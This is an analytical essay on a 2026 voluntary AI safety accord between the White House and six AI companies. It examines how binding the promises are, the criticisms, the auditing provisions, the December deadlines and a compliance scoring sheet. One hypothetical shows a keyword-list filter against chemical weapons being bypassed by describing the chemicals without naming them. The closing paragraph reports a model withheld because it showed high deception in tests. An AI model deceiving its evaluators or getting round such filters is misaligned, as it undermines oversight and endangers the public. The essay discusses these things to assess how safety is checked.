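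Some accounts of the Accord include promises that are not in it. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the companies committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. Amodei had proposed that in his September essay, but the Accord's third layer requires only an auditor or evaluator, who need not be embedded in the company. Musk described the arrangement as "generally grading each other's homework", according to Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), but the companies agreed to meet about standards, not to inspect one another.

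### Whether the companies promised anything, and to whom

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. He would strike both words from an agreement because nobody can prove a statement that uses them false. He finds "will" only in the promise to hold meetings.

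Martin is right about those words, but the sentence in which the companies call themselves "committed to doing this" goes further. "Doing this" means carrying out the steps listed just before it, so "committed" describes more than an attitude, unlike when a school says it is committed to excellence. The fairest reading is that each company has promised to adopt all four layers, though the wording is clumsy enough that a company could dispute this.

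The four layers look like six separate promises to the public. Each company answers for its own technology, no company's duties depend on another's, and the text mentions building trust with customers and the public. If Meta never found an auditor, Google would still have no excuse for dismissing its own auditor. The subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", happens to contain Gilbert's technical term, but the companies do not seem to have made a joint commitment in her sense, under which one company's failure would release the other five.

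The promise to meet is different because no company can keep it on its own. The leaders signed the same page, openly and on the same occasion, so their willingness to meet was common knowledge. Under both the exchange-of-promises and joint-commitment accounts, the companies have an agreement with one another to meet. It commits them to little, since they could meet every month and adopt no standards.

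Trump's role is harder to classify. He told reporters that he "signed it as president", but the text gives the government nothing to do. He is better described as the host, and perhaps as someone the companies made promises to, than as a party with duties of his own. The government's position became clearer on 3 December, when the companies gave officials dates for carrying out the four layers. If a company misses a date, the government can complain that it broke a promise to the government.

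The companies could also write the layers into their own safety policies. California law would then require a large developer to follow them until it changed its policy. Signing the Accord does not by itself create this duty.

### What "morally binding" could mean

Trump's phrase may have been just a cheerful way to concede that the Accord has no legal force. Taken literally, it means that a company would wrong someone by ignoring the Accord. Scanlon's account of promising supports this literal reading, because the companies deliberately assured the public that they would adopt certain safeguards, and many people wanted that assurance.

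Any moral duty the companies have under the accord comes from what they promised, because a president cannot create one by declaring it. The duty is therefore only as definite as the wording of their promises. A company that appointed no auditor would clearly have broken its promise, but it would be much harder to accuse one that appointed a timid auditor and gave it little to examine.

Public disbelief is also a weak defence for a company. The psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, summed up the Accord as including "Trust us" and "We agree not to be regulated", but signatories still owe what they promised, even to people who expected them to fail.

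### The Accord in court

A court would probably not treat the four layers as a contract, since the text is vague and the companies received nothing definite in return. National Law Review adds that the document sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. A customer who had relied on the Accord would have trouble showing that such a general text promised them anything specific.

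Other laws may still apply. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had cleared its model, the FTC could investigate that claim like any other. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that the regular meetings also carry some antitrust risk, because subscribers are already suing over the companies' September statements. Martin thinks Trump's signature could be read as a hint that federal antitrust enforcers would overlook the meetings, though he calls this unclear. Private plaintiffs could sue in any case, and the antitrust risk will depend more on what the companies discuss at the meetings than on their promise to hold them.

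### What the Accord is for

Reassurance is the purpose with the best evidence behind it. Zuckerberg wrote that the controls and audits "should give people more confidence" in what the companies are building, and Trump called the Accord "a form of protection". The timing also fits, because midterm elections were five weeks away and more than seven in ten voters in one poll preferred candidates who backed stricter rules for AI (cited in Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

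The Accord also shifted the administration's position, an effect that scores for the companies' compliance would not measure. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Officials had distrusted evaluators with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. After Trump signed a text calling for independent auditors, his officials could less easily reject the idea.

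Critics make three main objections.

The first criticism is that the Accord commits the companies to less than any of them had publicly demanded, as AI Central writes. Marcus notes that it does not mention slowing down. This criticism is fair as applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, given what their chief executives had said that month, but less fair as applied to Meta, which had not endorsed a slowdown. The Accord may still require something of the less cautious companies, even if it requires little of the most cautious one.

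Another objection is that the Accord favours established companies. AI Central argues that if Congress turned the four layers into law, the signatories would have written the rules and already complied with them, while smaller developers would have to pay for auditors and committees from scratch. That would depend on which companies the law covered. The existing state laws mostly spare small developers, but a law that copied the Accord's phrase "training and deploying" could cover many more companies. Crowell & Moring observes that few companies train frontier models but many deploy them. Even if the signatories benefited, that would not prove they signed the Accord for that reason.

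The meetings on standards raise a similar worry. When seven companies made the July 2023 commitments, Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that they wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". The companies have openly taken on that task under the Accord.

Finally, critics see the Accord as a substitute for law. The administration's supporters partly agree but consider this a merit. Sacks called the Accord "far better than waiting years for some international agreement". The Accord leaves the question open by stating that laws "may make sense" later. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known voluntary pledges would not be enough and had followed them with an executive order. Congress is now considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, includes many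 of the Accord's principles. Amodei's description of the Accord as "a start" will look accurate if signatories support making its four layers legal duties, but they will be using it as a substitute for law if they cite it as a reason to vote against the bill.

Townhall, a conservative outlet, argues that the market will enforce the Accord because companies that release unsafe AI risk lawsuits, lost customers and angry investors. Those are real penalties for a failure that people notice. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* emphasises, and customers can't punish a company for a bad audit they never hear about.

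### How its form compares with the 2023 commitments

The table applies the earlier checklist to both White House pledges. The Accord column covers the text of 29 September, before the companies accepted any dates.

| Item | July 2023 commitments | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | Mostly "commit to" and "will" | "Should" for the four layers, then "are committed"; "will" for the meetings |
| Duty-holder | Every signatory | Every signatory, though the text speaks of every company with frontier models |
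| Beneficiary | Users and the public; nobody has a stated right to complain | Customers and the public; nobody has a stated right to complain |
| Trigger | Often a major public release | Training and deployment |
| Date | No deadlines | No deadlines |
| Reporting | Public reports on significant new models | Reports to the board committee only |
| Reviewer | Nobody | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee |
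| Conditions on rivals | None | None |
| Amendment and exit | Companies intend to continue until similar regulation is in force | Nothing |

Martin considers the Accord less detailed than its predecessor, and on most subjects he is right. The Accord has no promises about protecting model weights, marking AI-generated images or rewarding people who report flaws. Companies no longer promise to tell the public what their models can and cannot do.

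The Accord is stronger, however, on checking whether companies keep their word. Nobody had that job in 2023, whereas the Accord creates three sets of checkers, one of them outside the company. It also covers models during training, when a company may already be using them internally, while many of the 2023 duties began only with a public release.

The weak point is that the auditor has to check only whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they were designed to do enough. Suppose Alder's control against chemical weapons blocks any request that contains a word from a list of 200 nerve agents and ingredients. The auditor types in all 200 words and the system blocks every one, so the control is operating as intended. But a user who describes the same chemicals without naming them gets an answer. A good auditor would report this, but Alder could still comply with the Accord if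 its auditor did not.

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made a similar but more general criticism, that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety" (quoted in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). The companies could address this by using their meetings to agree on minimum tests for each kind of danger.

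The accord also needs to define "independent." National Law Review notes that the text sets no auditor qualifications, independence rules or testing methods. Crowell & Moring reports that California adopted laws in October creating a process for validating AI auditors, which could supply some of the missing rules. The board committee's independence needs defining too, because a founder who controls most of a company's votes can replace directors who cause trouble. An assessor should ask who appoints the committee and who can dismiss it.

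The law required the agreements that Martin used to negotiate to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord does best on verifiability, because outsiders can verify that an auditor or a committee exists. But they cannot monitor what either finds, and nobody can enforce the result. Martin also argues that the Accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged, so each company still has to decide whether a dollar spent on safety is worth as much to it as a dollar spent on capability.

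### The federal task force and the December dates

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Crowell & Moring lists four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

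The task force is also considering how existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable for wrongdoing, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). This second job may matter more to the companies. When the task force first met, in the last week of October, Ferguson's FTC was already investigating some of the signatories. The task force has no legal power to enforce the Accord, but a company might hesitate to break a promise to an official who is also examining its safety claims.

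Members of the task force met all six companies on 3 December and settled dates for parts of the Accord. The White House's statement, as reported by CNA, contains commitments of different strength:

- *By 31 December 2026*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They also agreed to announce a process for implementing internal controls.
- *By 31 January 2027*, they "committed" to having minimum internal standards for those controls.
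- *Also by 31 January*, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

The dates are firm except the one for the committee to meet, which is an aim. However, announcing a process is much easier than having working controls. All of this comes from the government's account of the meeting, so a statement from each company accepting the dates would be better evidence.

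The December wording is broader than the Accord in one respect, because an auditor who monitors "model safety" could look beyond whether the controls work as designed. But the companies set no date for a first audit. An auditor hired on December 31 would have a month before the committee met, and the committee could review compliance without an audit report. The committee could even meet before the minimum standards exist, since the meeting and the standards have the same deadline.

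### A scoring sheet

An assessor can now break the Accord into indicators and fill in one sheet for each company. The evidence in the second column goes beyond the Accord's wording in places, because words such as "independent" and "empower" need a test. An assessor can use a different test, preferably one chosen before seeing the results.

| Indicator | Evidence that would satisfy it | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
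|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The company tests its models for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities | Published results in all three areas for its latest frontier model | No date | Ready to score from published test reports |
| 2. It has announced a process for implementing controls | A dated statement that names the areas covered | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| 3. It has minimum standards for its controls | A dated document, and the auditor's confirmation that staff use it | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
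| 4. An internal team can get problems fixed | The name of the team's head and a written power to require fixes | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| 5. It has an external auditor or evaluator | Confirmation from the auditor | 31 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI: met. Others: not yet due |
| 6. The auditor is independent | Published terms showing no equity, no other significant business with the company and freedom to report bad findings | Same as 5 | Depends on the auditor; METR takes no money from companies it evaluates |
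| 7. The auditor has assessed the controls, monitoring and detection | The auditor's own statement of what it examined and concluded | No date | No known assessment under the Accord |
| 8. An independent board committee receives the auditors' reports | The committee's rules and members, and the auditor's confirmation that it reported to them directly | No date | Undetermined |
| 9. The committee has reviewed compliance | The date of the meeting and a summary of its conclusions | 31 January 2027 (aim) | Not yet due |
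| 10. The company fixes the problems its checkers find | The auditor's comparison of reported problems with later tests | Continuous | Undetermined |
| 11. The companies meet regularly on standards | At least two dated meetings and a draft standard | No date | Undetermined; one score for the whole group |
| 12. A check created by the Accord has changed a decision about a model | Records from the time showing that the auditor or committee caused the change | No date | No known case |

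The first eleven indicators measure compliance, while the last measures effect. The last should be left out of the compliance score because a careful company might never give its auditor a reason to object.

Each score can be "met", "partly met", "not met", "no evidence" or "not yet due". A company that says nothing by 1 January should get "no evidence" on indicators 4 and 5, but "not met" on indicator 2, because it promised an announcement and silence breaks that promise. A missed board meeting should be treated differently from a missing auditor, because the company promised only to aim for the meeting. An assessor should ask what the company did to arrange one before recording a failure.

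Anthropic and OpenAI meet indicator 5 because evaluators have confirmed arrangements with both. OpenAI's November agreements do not settle whether it meets indicator 7, because they cover particular topics rather than its controls, monitoring and detection as a whole.

An assessor should score Nvidia on the whole sheet unless the company can show that none of its models counts as a frontier model. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker and might argue that parts of the sheet do not apply to it, but it also trains models and, according to the White House, accepted the same dates as the others.

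The leading developers would already meet indicator 1, because they were testing for these dangers years before the Accord. Indicator 5 is nearly as easy for Anthropic and OpenAI to meet. Seventeen days before their companies signed, Amodei and Altman had promised to admit outside evaluators, so both companies would probably have had evaluators anyway. An external auditor at xAI, which had made no such promise in September, would be better evidence that the Accord had an effect.

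AI Central goes further and asserts that every signatory already had all four layers. The December dates cast some doubt on this, since companies do not usually agree to form teams and hire auditors they already have, but the officials may have set those dates because they wanted the same list from everyone. To settle the matter, an assessor should record what each company had in place on 28 September, the day before the signing, and compare later scores with that record.

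Indicator 12 would show real change, but it must be compared with what companies already do without the Accord. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown high levels of deception in tests. OpenAI did this without the Accord, so a similar cancellation next year would not count by itself. It would count if the company's managers had wanted to release the model but gave way after the new auditor or board committee objected.
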